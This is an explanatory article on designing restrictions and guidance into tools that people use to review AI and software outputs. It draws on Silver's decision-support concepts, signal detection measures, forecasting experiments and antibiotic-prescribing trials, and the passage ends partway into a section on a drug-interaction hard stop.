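# Designing constraints and guidance into tools for humans reviewing AI outputs

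## How a review tool can limit or steer its user

Many organisations have a person review what a piece of software proposes before it takes effect. The reviewer, who can accept, change or reject the proposal, may be a doctor with a suggested prescription, a judge with a risk score, or a programmer deciding whether an AI agent (a program that carries out a task by taking actions) may run a command. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), has warned that adding a person to an automated decision does not by itself improve outcomes, often because it is implemented poorly. A large part of the implementation is the screen the reviewer works through, which limits what the reviewer can do and influences what the reviewer decides. Researchers on decision software have had names for these two effects since around 1990.

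### A file waiting to be sent

Suppose an AI agent has prepared a quarterly report for a small company and is about to email it to an outside address. It stops and shows an approval prompt, a request for permission to take a specific action. The simplest version reads "Allow this action?" above two buttons, Allow and Deny. The reviewer cannot tell from this which file will be sent, or to whom. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists two commercial products with prompts of this kind and concludes that they leave users more or less guessing.

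*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends showing the reviewer a plain-language summary of the proposed action, a colour indicating how hard it is to undo, and an expandable panel giving the agent's reasons for it. An email to an outsider would be red because nobody can recall it. The handbook also recommends a third button, Modify, which would let the reviewer correct the email's address before approving it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers using Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock Agents, can similarly ask the user for a simple confirmation or hand back control so that the user can change the details of the action.

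The designer can also restrict or steer the reviewer's decision. The tool might disable the buttons for ten seconds, require a typed reason before Allow works, or hide Allow for files marked confidential until a manager agrees. It might also just show a recommendation, such as "Recommended: deny".

### Restrictiveness

Mark Silver, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a vocabulary for such choices between 1988 and 1991. He studied decision support systems, programs that help managers with judgments too loosely structured to automate. Most writing on these systems was about how to build them. In *Descriptive Analysis for Computer-Based Decision Support*, Silver (1988) argued that the field also needed a way to describe what the systems contained and how they differed.

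Restrictiveness is Silver's term for the degree to which a tool limits its user to some of the possible ways of reaching a decision. In *User Prescriptions of Decision Support System Restrictiveness*, Silver (1988) pointed out that a manager who relies on a program gives up every way of deciding that the program does not offer, and that a designer can choose those limits on purpose. For example, a screen with only Allow and Deny prevents a reviewer from choosing "send it, but to the other address", and a ten-second delay prevents them from deciding at a glance.

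Silver then tested whether restrictiveness is a fixed property of a program. His subjects used three systems and ranked them from most to least restrictive. Their rankings agreed to a significant degree but also differed substantially, so a designer cannot tell how restrictive a tool is from a list of its features. An experienced reviewer may fill in a required reason box in four seconds, while a newcomer who doesn't know what counts as a good reason may get stuck there.

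Limits can also narrow what people notice. Seow (2011) gave people either a more or a less restrictive decision aid and found that users of the more restrictive one were worse at identifying items the aid did not specifically prompt them to look for. On the file screen, a compulsory checklist with "right recipient?" and "right version?" may well improve checking on those two points, but it could also make the reviewer more likely to miss a hidden sheet of salaries in the spreadsheet.

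### Guidance, intended or not

Guidance applies to the decisions a tool leaves to its user. Dellermann (2021), in *Accelerating Entrepreneurial Decision-Making Through Hybrid Intelligence*, quotes Silver's later definition of guidance as design features that have, or are meant to have, the effect of "enlightening, swaying or directing" users as they exercise the discretion the system grants them. Restrictiveness determines how much discretion users have, and guidance influences how they use it.

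Silver (1990), in *Decision Support Systems*, connected both attributes to the designer's aims. Some designers want to move users towards a particular way of deciding, which he called directed change, while others want users to find their own way. He set out four strategies for directed change and five for nondirected change, each built from the two attributes. A company that wants reviewers to open and read every outgoing file is seeking directed change. Its tool can either withhold the Allow button until the file has been open for a while or advise reviewers to read the file first.

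In *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support*, Silver (1991) classified deliberate guidance by its target, form and mode.

The target of guidance is the judgment it is about. Guidance may help users choose what to do next, as in "open the attachment first", or help them make a choice within their current activity, as in "this address looks wrong".

The form of guidance matters most for reviewers. Suggestive guidance recommends a decision, while informative guidance supplies relevant information without recommending one. Silver also described quasi-suggestive guidance, which makes no explicit recommendation but lets the user directly infer one. A red border round the Allow button is an example.

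The mode is how the guidance is created. In the predefined mode, the designer writes it in advance, such as a fixed warning for every outside address. In the dynamic mode, the system learns as people use it, and might flag a recipient the company has never written to. In the participative mode, users help determine what guidance they get. Later researchers extended the scheme. Dellermann lists ten dimensions, including timing (before, during or after the activity) and whether the guidance appears automatically or only on request.

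A review tool can suggest an answer even when it withholds its recommendation. Schemmer, Kühl and Satzger (2021), in *Intelligent Decision Assistance Versus Automated Decision-Making*, proposed that AI tools for skilled workers should explain what the AI found relevant but withhold its recommendation. Their evidence includes an experiment in which people judged whether a text was deceptive. People working alone were right 60.4% of the time. Accuracy was 70.7% when people saw relevant words highlighted, in colours that showed whether each word counted towards or against deception, but not the AI's verdict. However, a reader can easily guess the verdict when most of the highlights are one colour, so the gain may have come partly from the tool hinting at the answer.

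Neither suggestive nor informative guidance is always better. In *On the effectiveness of decisional guidance*, Montazemi and colleagues (1996) tested both in two experiments with 282 people. Suggestive guidance worked better on the simpler task, and informative guidance worked better on the more complex one. In *Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance*, Parkes (2010) gave 122 novices a program that advised whether to liquidate a failing business. Its three versions used the same decision model, but one offered suggestions on interim judgments, one offered definitions of terms, and one offered neither. Suggestions in particular brought the novices' results closer to the opinion of three experts. The experiment used a single case, on which the experts agreed, so it measured how well guidance moves novices towards a right answer. Reviewers of AI outputs also have to reject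 wrong answers. Schemmer and colleagues cite later work by Parkes in which suggestive guidance could lead people to rely too heavily on the software's advice, while informative guidance did not.

Silver's typology covers deliberate guidance, but he held that software also guides its users inadvertently. A spreadsheet makes it easy to change one number in last year's plan and tedious to start a new plan, which favours small revisions whether or not the designer intended that. On the file screen, the designer has to decide which button comes first, which one the Enter key presses and how many clicks each answer takes, so the screen steers its user even if the designer adds no deliberate guidance. Silver, quoted by Parkes, describes the choice as one between "accepting the effects of inadvertent guidance and opting to guide deliberately".

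### Where the common features fall

Silver's terms predate AI agents by decades, but the features of the file screen fit them fairly easily. Two more definitions help. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from what the software recommends or proposes. A hard stop is a block that the user cannot pass from the same screen, or can pass only with someone else's approval.

| Feature | On the file screen | In Silver's terms |
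|---|---|---|
| Forced justification | Allow works only after the reviewer types a reason | Restrictive: no decision without a stated reason |
| Limited override | The tool recommends Deny, and only a manager can allow | Restrictive; here a hard stop |
| Forced pause | Both buttons stay grey for ten seconds | Restrictive: no instant decision |
| Recommendation | "Recommended: deny" | Suggestive guidance |
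| Factual warning | "This address is outside the company" | Informative guidance |
| Coloured warning | A red border round Allow | Quasi-suggestive guidance |

Few features fit only one category. If a tool requires a reason for denying but not for allowing, the requirement is formally a restriction, but in practice it pushes reviewers towards Allow. A forced pause with a blank screen only delays the reviewer, but a pause may be more useful if the reviewer can read the file's contents while waiting. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (2011), a forecasting study, directly compares software that restricted its users with software that advised them.

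*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, makes a related distinction between monitoring (knowing what the system is doing and what the risks are) and intervention (having the opportunity and the means to stop or change it). Guidance mostly helps with monitoring, while restrictions mostly affect intervention. A designer who restricts overrides to prevent careless ones also reduces the reviewer's power to intervene.

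### Two rates

Judging whether any of these features helps requires two measures. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful outputs that the reviewer stops, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound outputs stopped. Both come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how observers tell a signal from background noise, where they are called the hit rate and the false alarm rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

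Neither the catch rate nor the false rejection rate means much alone. Without looking at any requests, a reviewer can get a catch rate of 100% by denying them all, or a false rejection rate of zero by allowing them all.

The rates also conceal how many cases lie behind them. Take 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 10%:

| | Harmful | Sound | Total |
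|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 | 99 | 105 |
| Allowed | 4 | 891 | 895 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The reviewer stops 6 harmful actions and 99 sound ones, so about one stop in 18 is justified. The reviewer gets 897 of the 1,000 decisions right, but someone who allowed every action would get 990 right, so accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare. Whether stopping 6 harmful actions is worth 99 needless interruptions depends on what the actions are. If the 6 are leaks of customer data and each interruption takes a minute, most companies would accept the interruptions.

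Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a catch rate might rise. The reviewer may have become better at telling harmful actions from sound ones, which is called sensitivity. Or the reviewer may merely demand less evidence before rejecting, a shift in what the theory calls the criterion. In the standard version of the theory, which assumes bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the formulas are

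sensitivity d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

criterion c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the reviewer in the table, d′ is about 1.53 and c about 0.51. A lower c means a greater readiness to reject, as in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses the same two quantities for language models that oversee recommendations.

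Now suppose a new warning lifts the catch rate to 80%. If sensitivity has not changed, the false rejection rate must rise to about 24%, and the reviewer stops 8 harmful actions and about 242 sound ones. The warning has made the reviewer more suspicious without improving their ability to tell harmful actions from sound ones. If the false rejection rate stays at 10%, d′ has risen to about 2.1 and that ability has improved. Readers cannot tell these two cases apart from a report that gives only the catch rate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that the usual measures in research on AI assistance, accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not show whether a design has changed how much evidence people require.

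### What effort does to the decision

Restrictions make reviewers do extra work, often more for one answer than for the other. *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection* (Todd and Benbasat, 1999) argues that designers of decision software change which strategies people choose by making some easier and others harder. A small model, made for this text and not a published result, illustrates how strong the effect could be.

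Let p be the chance, in the reviewer's estimate, that the action is harmful. Passing a harmful action costs the reviewer L, and blocking a sound one costs F. Rejecting takes effort c_r and approving takes effort c_a, in the same units. The expected cost of rejecting is then c_r + (1 − p)F, and that of approving is c_a + pL. A reviewer who wants the lower cost rejects when

p > (c_r − c_a + F) / (L + F)

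With L = 100, F = 5 and equal effort, the threshold is 5/105, or 4.8%. Adding ten units of effort to rejection, for instance by requiring a written reason each time, raises it to 15/105, or 14.3%. The reviewer now approves actions with a one-in-ten chance of harm, although their estimate of the risk hasn't changed. Adding three units to approval instead lowers the threshold to 1.9%, and adding ten pushes it below zero, so the reviewer's best policy is to reject everything. If both answers require the same extra effort, the threshold doesn't change.

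The change looks larger still when the model uses the earlier reviewer's sensitivity and 10 harmful actions in 1,000. Raising the threshold from 4.8% to 14.3% cuts the share of harmful actions caught from about 39% to about 14%, and the number of sound actions stopped from about 35 to 5. Someone who counted only the sound actions stopped would conclude that requiring a reason had worked. The reviewer in the table, who catches 60% of harmful actions and stops 10% of sound ones, behaves as though the threshold were near 2%.

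Recommendations and warnings change p, the probability the reviewer assigns to an action being harmful. For example, a warning might appear on half of all harmful actions and 5% of sound ones. Among 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, it would mark 5 harmful ones and about 50 sound ones, so a marked action has roughly a 9% chance of being harmful. With nothing else to go on, the reviewer rejects it on the screen where the threshold is 4.8% and approves it on the screen where the threshold is 14.3%. Signal detection theory supports this treatment. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) notes that a person with an alarm system should use two criteria, rejecting more readily when the alarm has sounded.

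The model counts only the effort and harm that the reviewer bears. If the harm would fall on customers and nobody would trace it to the reviewer, L might be 20 instead of 100, and the threshold with equal effort would be 20%. Employers and regulators may assign L a quite different value.

The largest omission is that the calculation holds p fixed while the effort changes. A reviewer who has to write down why a file may leave the company might open it to find a reason, and then discover the salaries. This kind of friction changes p, and it can raise sensitivity as well as move the threshold. The case for forced justification rests entirely on this effect, and only testing can show whether people who must give a reason examine the file more carefully or just type something.

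### Three ways for review to fail

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. The 4 harmful actions in the table that got past the reviewer are all examples. Psychologists often attribute overreliance to automation bias, in which people accept the software's answer instead of investigating for themselves, as Schemmer and colleagues describe. Suggestive guidance risks encouraging this because it gives reviewers an answer to accept.

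Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt that a person sees repeatedly. Writers on AI agents call a closely related problem approval fatigue, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses to describe users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the model, a habituated reviewer stops estimating p for each action and relies on past experience, in which 99 requests in 100 were fine. That implies a 1% chance of a problem, which is below both thresholds, so the reviewer allows every request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that a long run of Allow clicks may come from habit or hurry rather than growing trust, so no one can tell from the approval record why the reviewer allowed the requests.

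A workaround is a way of satisfying or avoiding a tool's requirement without doing the checking it was meant to produce. *Designing Process Guidance Systems* (Morana, Kroenung and colleagues, 2019) describes workarounds as less demanding strategies that people turn to when they do not know the official procedure well. Busy people who do know the procedure also have reasons to use them. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that users of coding agents sometimes switch off approval prompts altogether. On the file screen, a reviewer can answer email during the ten-second pause, or paste a stock phrase such as "checked, fine to send" into the reason box. The company then has a written justification for every file sent, including the one with the salaries, even though the reviewer may not have checked them.

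## Forecasting software that blocked or advised against small changes

In many companies a program forecasts next month's demand for each product, and a manager then changes the figures that look wrong. Some of this reviewing is valuable, because the manager may know about something missing from the program's data, such as a supermarket's planned sales promotion. Much of it is wasted. Paul Goodwin, Robert Fildes, Michael Lawrence and Greg Stephens, in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, cite a food company whose managers changed 91% of the program's forecasts. At a drug company, managers spent about 80 hours a month in meetings to agree on changes, but the changes improved only 51.3% of the forecasts.

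Earlier field research had found that large changes to forecasts tend to help, because people usually make them to account for a known event, while small changes tend to be useless or harmful. Forecasters make small changes because they see patterns in random variation, hedge when they are unsure about news, or want to justify their jobs. A tool that refuses small changes therefore seems sensible, and Goodwin and his colleagues tested one against a tool that only gave advice.

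### The promotion task

The 130 participants were graduate and final-year business students in Sydney. Each played a forecaster at a manufacturer that supplies supermarkets. The screen showed 30 months of past demand for one product, the program's forecast for the next month and a message board. Participants worked through 41 months, accepting each forecast or replacing it with their own.

In nine of the months, the message board showed news of a promotion and the extra sales from similar ones, for instance 45 and 57 units. In another seven, it showed only rumours, such as a sales manager's hunch, which were either contradictory or little better than chance. The remaining 25 months had no news. The program's forecasts did not account for promotions, so the sound policy was to change the forecast only in promotion months.

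A control group of 44 people could change any forecast by any amount. A second group of 44 could only make changes above a minimum size. If they tried a smaller one, a message appeared: "The system will not allow adjustments of [x] units or less." They were also told that the system permitted changes only for major factors missing from the forecast. They could then enter a larger change or accept the program's figure. For products with steady demand, x was 31 units, about two standard deviations of the random variation, so an ordinary month would rarely need a change that big. For products with erratic demand, a limit of two standard deviations would have blocked changes for genuine promotion effects, so the researchers set x at 51 units, about one standard deviation.

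The other 42 people received suggestive guidance, but only when they departed from the sound policy. Anyone who tried to change a forecast in a month without a promotion saw "Are you sure that you want to change the statistical forecast?" and a warning that any change was "likely to reduce accuracy". Anyone who left a promotion month alone saw "You are advised to consider adjusting the statistical forecast" and an explanation that the forecast could not include the extra sales. To go against the advice, they had to press a button such as "Yes, I still want to change the forecast".

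| | Control | Minimum size | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts changed, months without news | 21.2% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Forecasts changed, rumour months | 51.0% | 38.6% | 39.5% |
| Forecasts changed, promotion months | 76.0% | 61.4% | 88.4% |
| Average size of a change | 23.2% | 31.2% | 16.9% |
| Average forecast error | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% |

The shares of forecasts changed are calculated from the counts that Goodwin and colleagues give for each step of the decision. The errors are measured against underlying demand, before the researchers added random variation, because nobody could be expected to forecast that variation. On this measure, the minimum size for changes made forecasts significantly worse than the control group's, and the advice made no difference. But measured against actual demand, which includes the random variation, the advice group had smaller errors than the control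 group (22.4% against 25.1%).

Leaving all the program's forecasts unchanged would have given an error of 22.4% against underlying demand, lower than any of the three groups achieved. The control group's changes reduced the error in promotion months from 30.2% to 22.7%. But that gain was outweighed because their changes raised the error from 19.6% to 22.9% in months without news, which were far more common, and from 22.4% to 26.3% in rumour months.

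### How the minimum size backfired

The restriction reduced needless changes, but it also reduced useful ones, mostly because people did not attempt them. People in the restricted group tried to change only 64.9% of promotion forecasts, compared with 76.0% in the control group. One likely reason is that they learned of the limit only when the software refused a change. After a couple of refusals in ordinary months, a person could easily have concluded that changes were not worth the trouble, even in a month that needed one.

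The restriction also encouraged oversized changes. The software blocked 169 attempts, and after 90 of them the person worked around the block by entering a larger number.

Suppose the program forecasts 300 units, underlying demand is 310, and a forecaster who has heard an encouraging rumour enters 315. The change would halve the error, from 10 units to 5. The software blocks it because an increase of 15 is under the limit of 31, so the forecaster enters the smallest permitted increase, 32, for a forecast of 332. The error is now 22 units, more than twice that of the original forecast.

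If a forecast is off by n units and the forecaster changes it by a units in the right direction, the error shrinks only when a is less than 2n. When the smallest permitted change is 32 units, a forecaster who enlarges a blocked change can improve the forecast only if it was off by more than 16 units. Few forecasts are off by that much in ordinary months. The block can help in a promotion month, when a forecast may need an extra 50 units. A cautious forecaster who tries to add 25 units and then raises the change to 40 reduces the remaining error from 25 units to 10.

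The results fit this arithmetic. In months without news, 92.9% of the enlarged changes made the forecast worse, as did 78.6% in rumour months. In promotion months, 73.5% improved the forecast, but not by enough to make up for the useful changes that people never attempted. The restricted group's error in promotion months was 28.9%, barely below that of the untouched forecasts.

People ran into the block less often as the experiment went on, but their decisions came no closer to the sound policy over time than the control group's did. They had probably learned how to avoid the message rather than when to change a forecast. The restriction did not save them time either.

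### Why the advice achieved so little

The advice improved people's decisions in every kind of month. If changing a promotion forecast counts as a catch and changing any other forecast as a false rejection, the control group had a catch rate of 76% and a false rejection rate of 28%. The minimum size lowered both, to 61% and 20%. The advice raised the catch rate to 88% and lowered the false rejection rate to 22%. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.3 for the control group, 1.1 with the minimum size and 2.0 with the advice.

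That improvement came from information the designers had given the software about which months had promotions. A tool with such reliable information about an AI's outputs could correct many of them itself.

More surprisingly, better decisions about when to change a forecast did not reduce the average error. This was partly because people mostly ignored advice to leave forecasts alone. They overrode it 77% of the time in months without news and 78% of the time in rumour months, and most of those changes made the forecast worse. They accepted advice to make a change more often, but still only 48% of the time. The people it persuaded also had less idea what to enter. Their changes improved the forecast in 61% of cases, compared with 80% for people who had decided on a change unprompted. If everyone had left forecasts alone in months without promotions and done as well as the control group in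 promotion months, the average error would have been about 20.8%.

Goodwin and colleagues suggest that people may have discounted the advice because they had not asked for it, or resented it because it challenged a decision they had already made. They also think that a terse warning had less influence than a vivid rumour about heavy rain. They point out that people ignored the advice most often in rumour months, but the difference was very small (78% against 77%). The rumours clearly led more people to attempt a change, but there is little sign that they made people more likely to ignore the warning.

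Participants also liked the advice less than the block. When asked whether forecasters in companies would find the system acceptable, the restricted group rated it 3.35 out of 5 on average and the advice group 2.85. The advice interrupted people more often, on about 11 forecasts per person compared with 4 for the block. But within the groups, people who were interrupted more did not rate the system lower, so the number of interruptions alone probably doesn't explain the difference in ratings.

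The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Goodwin in which forced justification worked better. Requiring a reason for each change significantly reduced needless changes without reducing useful ones. Even having to answer "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced needless changes. If effort were all that mattered, requiring a reason should have discouraged useful changes too. Perhaps it discouraged only needless ones because a promotion is easy to give as a reason, while a hunch about a graph is hard to put into words.

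### Suggestions may improve the advice and not the decision

Goodwin's software told people what to do, but it could instead have given them information, such as how often past rumours had turned out to be right. *On the effectiveness of decisional guidance* compared these two approaches in experiments on the early stage of a judgment, when a person works out what the problem is. Suggestions worked better on the simpler task, and information worked better on the harder one. On the harder task, people with information also did better than people with only pencil and paper, while people with suggestions did not do significantly better. A designer who expects reviewers to face difficult cases therefore has some reason to prefer information, although two tasks are a weak basis for a general rule.

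Parkes's insolvency experiment shows where a suggestion can lose its effect. Novices first decided without help whether to liquidate a failing business or let it keep trading. They then answered the program's questions about the case, received its recommendation and decided again. The recommendation depended on their answers, so guidance could improve it by helping them answer well. For example, one question was whether the insolvency practitioner would get paid. The version with suggestions proposed an answer based on what the user had already entered about the available funds and possible legal challenges.

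| Share choosing liquidation, as the experts did | Suggestions | Definitions | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice's first decision | 31 of 43 | 22 of 41 | 18 of 38 |
| Program's recommendation | 41 of 43 | 29 of 41 | 22 of 38 |
| Novice's final decision | 34 of 43 | 25 of 41 | 22 of 38 |

The program recommended liquidation to 95% of users when it gave suggestions and to 58% when it gave no guidance. Parkes found that the type of guidance significantly affected the program's recommendation but not the user's final decision. The number of novices who agreed with the experts rose by three with suggestions, three with definitions and four with no guidance. Parkes also notes that more of them would have agreed with the experts if every novice had followed the program.

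Novices who received a recommendation to liquidate were far more likely to choose liquidation, even after allowing for their first decision. That doesn't prove the recommendation persuaded them, since novices who already leaned towards liquidation would tend to answer the questions in ways that favoured it.

### Limits on how far a forecast can move

The opposite restriction is a maximum size for changes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether this limit would make people more willing to use an algorithm that they know makes mistakes. Participants predicted real American high school students' percentiles on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could rely on a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, or make their own forecasts without seeing the model's. More accurate forecasts earned them more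 money.

In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts and 76% chose it when they could move each one by up to 10 percentiles. In the second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, and 71%, 71% and 68% chose it when the limits were 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. People evidently wanted some control over the forecasts, but the size of the limit made little difference to their choice.

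Accuracy also improved, mainly because more people used the model and not because they corrected its mistakes. People's own forecasts were much worse than the model's, so any design that persuaded more of them to use it reduced the average error. In the third study, 818 participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for those who used the model with changes of up to 10 percentiles, 18.2 for those who used it unchanged, 20.3 for those who could change it freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own forecasts. The difference between the first two figures is not statistically significant, so the limited changes had no measurable effect on accuracy. Free changes increased the error because people moved further from the model's forecasts. In the first round, people who worked under the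 limit were about as satisfied with their method as people who could change forecasts freely.

A replication confirms the effect on uptake but gives less support for limiting the size of changes. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals with a model that was off by about 80 bikes on average. Among those who could change its predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who could not change them. The average error was 128 bikes with no changes allowed, 110 with limited changes and 100 with free changes, but the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Everyone in the free-change group saw the model's predictions because they could not decline to use it, whereas people in the other groups who declined it worked without them. Showing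 graphs of how the model used each factor had no significant effect on uptake or accuracy.

### Using a forecast is different from catching its errors

People who agree to use a model are judging its general quality, and in the first two studies by Dietvorst and colleagues they did so before seeing any of the forecasts they would work on. To catch errors, they would have to judge each forecast separately and have some evidence that it was wrong. Allowing changes of up to 2 percentiles raised uptake by about 20 percentage points, but even someone who used the full allowance correctly could remove only about a ninth of the model's average error.

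Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured both with the same student task. Their 292 participants chose between forecasts from the model and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the forecast unchanged. When they could change it by any amount, that share rose by 7 percentage points, but the average error also rose, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

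These participants changed 63% of the forecasts, so they were not rubber-stamping, but they targeted their changes poorly. They changed 60% of the worst quarter of forecasts, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the others. When they changed forecasts, they moved the worst ones by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3.

The participants had the same nine facts as the model, which probably explains much of this. When a student does far better or worse than their profile suggests, the model's forecast is badly wrong, and the profile misleads the participant too. People may do better when they can judge a model by its record. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that managers who choose among forecasting models do not always pick the best but are often good at avoiding the worst, and that having the choice can reduce the changes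 they make later.

In promotion months, however, Goodwin's forecasters had information from the message board that the program had left out. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that a tight limit may not improve accuracy in such cases. If a promotion will increase sales by 50 units and the software allows changes of at most 10, the forecast will still be at least 40 units short, however well the forecaster understands the promotion.

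## Required reasons and hard stops in drug prescribing

The students in Goodwin's experiment risked nothing worse than an inaccurate forecast. Hospitals and clinics have tried similar restrictions in prescribing, where blocking the wrong order can delay a patient's treatment. One randomised trial in the United States asked clinicians to give written reasons for prescribing antibiotics, and another blocked a dangerous drug combination almost completely.

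### From a notice to a block

Electronic prescribing software checks each order against the patient's record and shows an alert when the order breaks a rule, such as one about doses, allergies or drug interactions. For example, it shows an alert if a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed.

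The mildest alert is a notice beside the order, which the doctor can ignore. A soft stop interrupts the doctor but lets the order through after a response. According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, that response is usually just an acknowledgement. A Yale review of hard stops (Powers and colleagues, 2018), summarised in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, defines soft stops more strictly, as alerts that let the doctor proceed after entering a reason, which makes them a kind of forced justification. The strictest alert is the hard stop, which a pharmacist can sometimes lift. The Yale team reports that 6% to 8% of all electronic orders trigger alerts, and clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95% of those alerts.

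In drug prescribing, software objects to orders that clinicians propose, whereas reviewers of AI outputs judge what software proposes. In both settings, busy professionals get used to a prompt they must deal with before moving on, look for the quickest way past it and sometimes give up on a sound decision because of it.

The effect of having to give a reason carries over less well to AI review. A doctor who orders an antibiotic has usually seen the patient and has some reason for the order, even if a poor one. Someone about to approve an AI agent's email may not have thought about it at all. Requiring a reason might therefore help more here, by making the reviewer look at the email for the first time, or it might help less, because the reviewer can copy the agent's explanation. The designers of the prescribing alerts also knew in advance which orders were usually wrong, an advantage few designers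 of AI tools have.

### Written reasons for unnecessary antibiotics

Antibiotics do not work against colds or influenza, but doctors often prescribe them for these illnesses, which adds to antibiotic resistance. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker et al., 2016) tested three ways of reducing such prescriptions among 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. After collecting 18 months of prescribing data, the researchers randomly assigned each practice to none, one, two or all three of the interventions for another 18 months. All the clinicians, including the control group, received education about the prescribing guidelines. The intervention period included about 17,000 visits for respiratory infections that did not call for antibiotics.

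The first intervention, suggested alternatives, was a form of suggestive guidance in which the record system proposed treatments other than antibiotics. The second, accountable justification, prompted clinicians to explain why they were about to prescribe an antibiotic. According to the USC Schaeffer Center (2016), the prompt told them that their answer would appear in the patient's record as an "antibiotic justification note". If they wrote nothing, the record would show "no justification given". The third, peer comparison, was a monthly email, separate from the prescribing screen, that compared each clinician's rate of unnecessary prescriptions with the rates of the colleagues who had the lowest.

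| | Unnecessary prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Change relative to controls, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |

The rate fell by 18 points with accountable justification and by 11 points in the control group, so Meeker and colleagues could credit the prompt with a reduction of 7 points. The education, a general decline in such prescribing, and the clinicians' knowledge that researchers were watching probably all contributed to the drop in the control group. The estimated effect of suggested alternatives was almost as large as that of peer comparison, but it was not statistically significant.

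These rates cover only visits at which the guidelines advised against antibiotics. Like a catch rate, they measure how often clinicians avoided a bad prescription, but they cannot show whether clinicians also withheld antibiotics from patients who needed them. The design limited that risk by asking for a reason only when the recorded diagnosis did not justify an antibiotic, so a diagnosis of pneumonia, for example, would not trigger the prompt. Patients whose apparent cold was really something more serious were still at risk.

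Clinicians can also get around a prompt that depends on the diagnosis by recording a different one. A smaller pilot of the same three interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, helps to check for this because it tracked prescribing for all respiratory infections together. Moving patients from one respiratory diagnosis to another cannot lower that combined rate, which fell from 38.7% to 24.2% in a year, so relabelling cannot explain the whole decline. However, the pilot found no significant effect of any intervention on prescribing for colds and similar illnesses, or for sinusitis and sore throats. For colds and similar illnesses, the overall rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, which left little room for differences between interventions. The pilot covered only about 3,100 visits in its intervention year, so it could easily have missed an effect of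 the size that the main trial later found.

### After the prompts stopped

The researchers ended all three interventions after 18 months and followed the clinicians for another year. The figures below come from CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The follow-up used its own statistical model, so its starting rates differ slightly from the trial's final rates.

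| Unnecessary prescribing | When the interventions ended | A year later | Gap with controls at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8, then 3.0 points |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1, then 1.6 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4, then 5.5 points |

Accountable justification lost most of its advantage, and a year later only the peer comparison group still differed significantly from the controls. The researchers suggested that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the peer comparison emails had never been part of the prescribing screen. The emails might also have led clinicians to see careful prescribing as part of being a good doctor.

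The prompt to write a reason seems to have worked mainly while it was on the screen. If writing reasons had taught clinicians when antibiotics are useless, the benefit should have lasted longer. The prompt may have made clinicians think again about each patient, or made antibiotics more troublesome to prescribe, as in the threshold model, where extra effort for one answer favours the other. Either effect would disappear with the prompt, so the follow-up cannot distinguish them. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) notes that the participants had volunteered and came from selected practices. Clinicians who resent such prompts might respond differently.

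If an organisation requires reviewers of AI outputs to give reasons, then drops the requirement after a few months, the reviewers may not keep checking carefully.

### A near hard stop on a dangerous combination

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger restriction on the warfarin combination. Strom told Penn Medicine that he chose this combination because it is one of the very few drug interactions that research has shown to matter. He expected doctors who ignored ordinary alerts to respond to a more forceful one.

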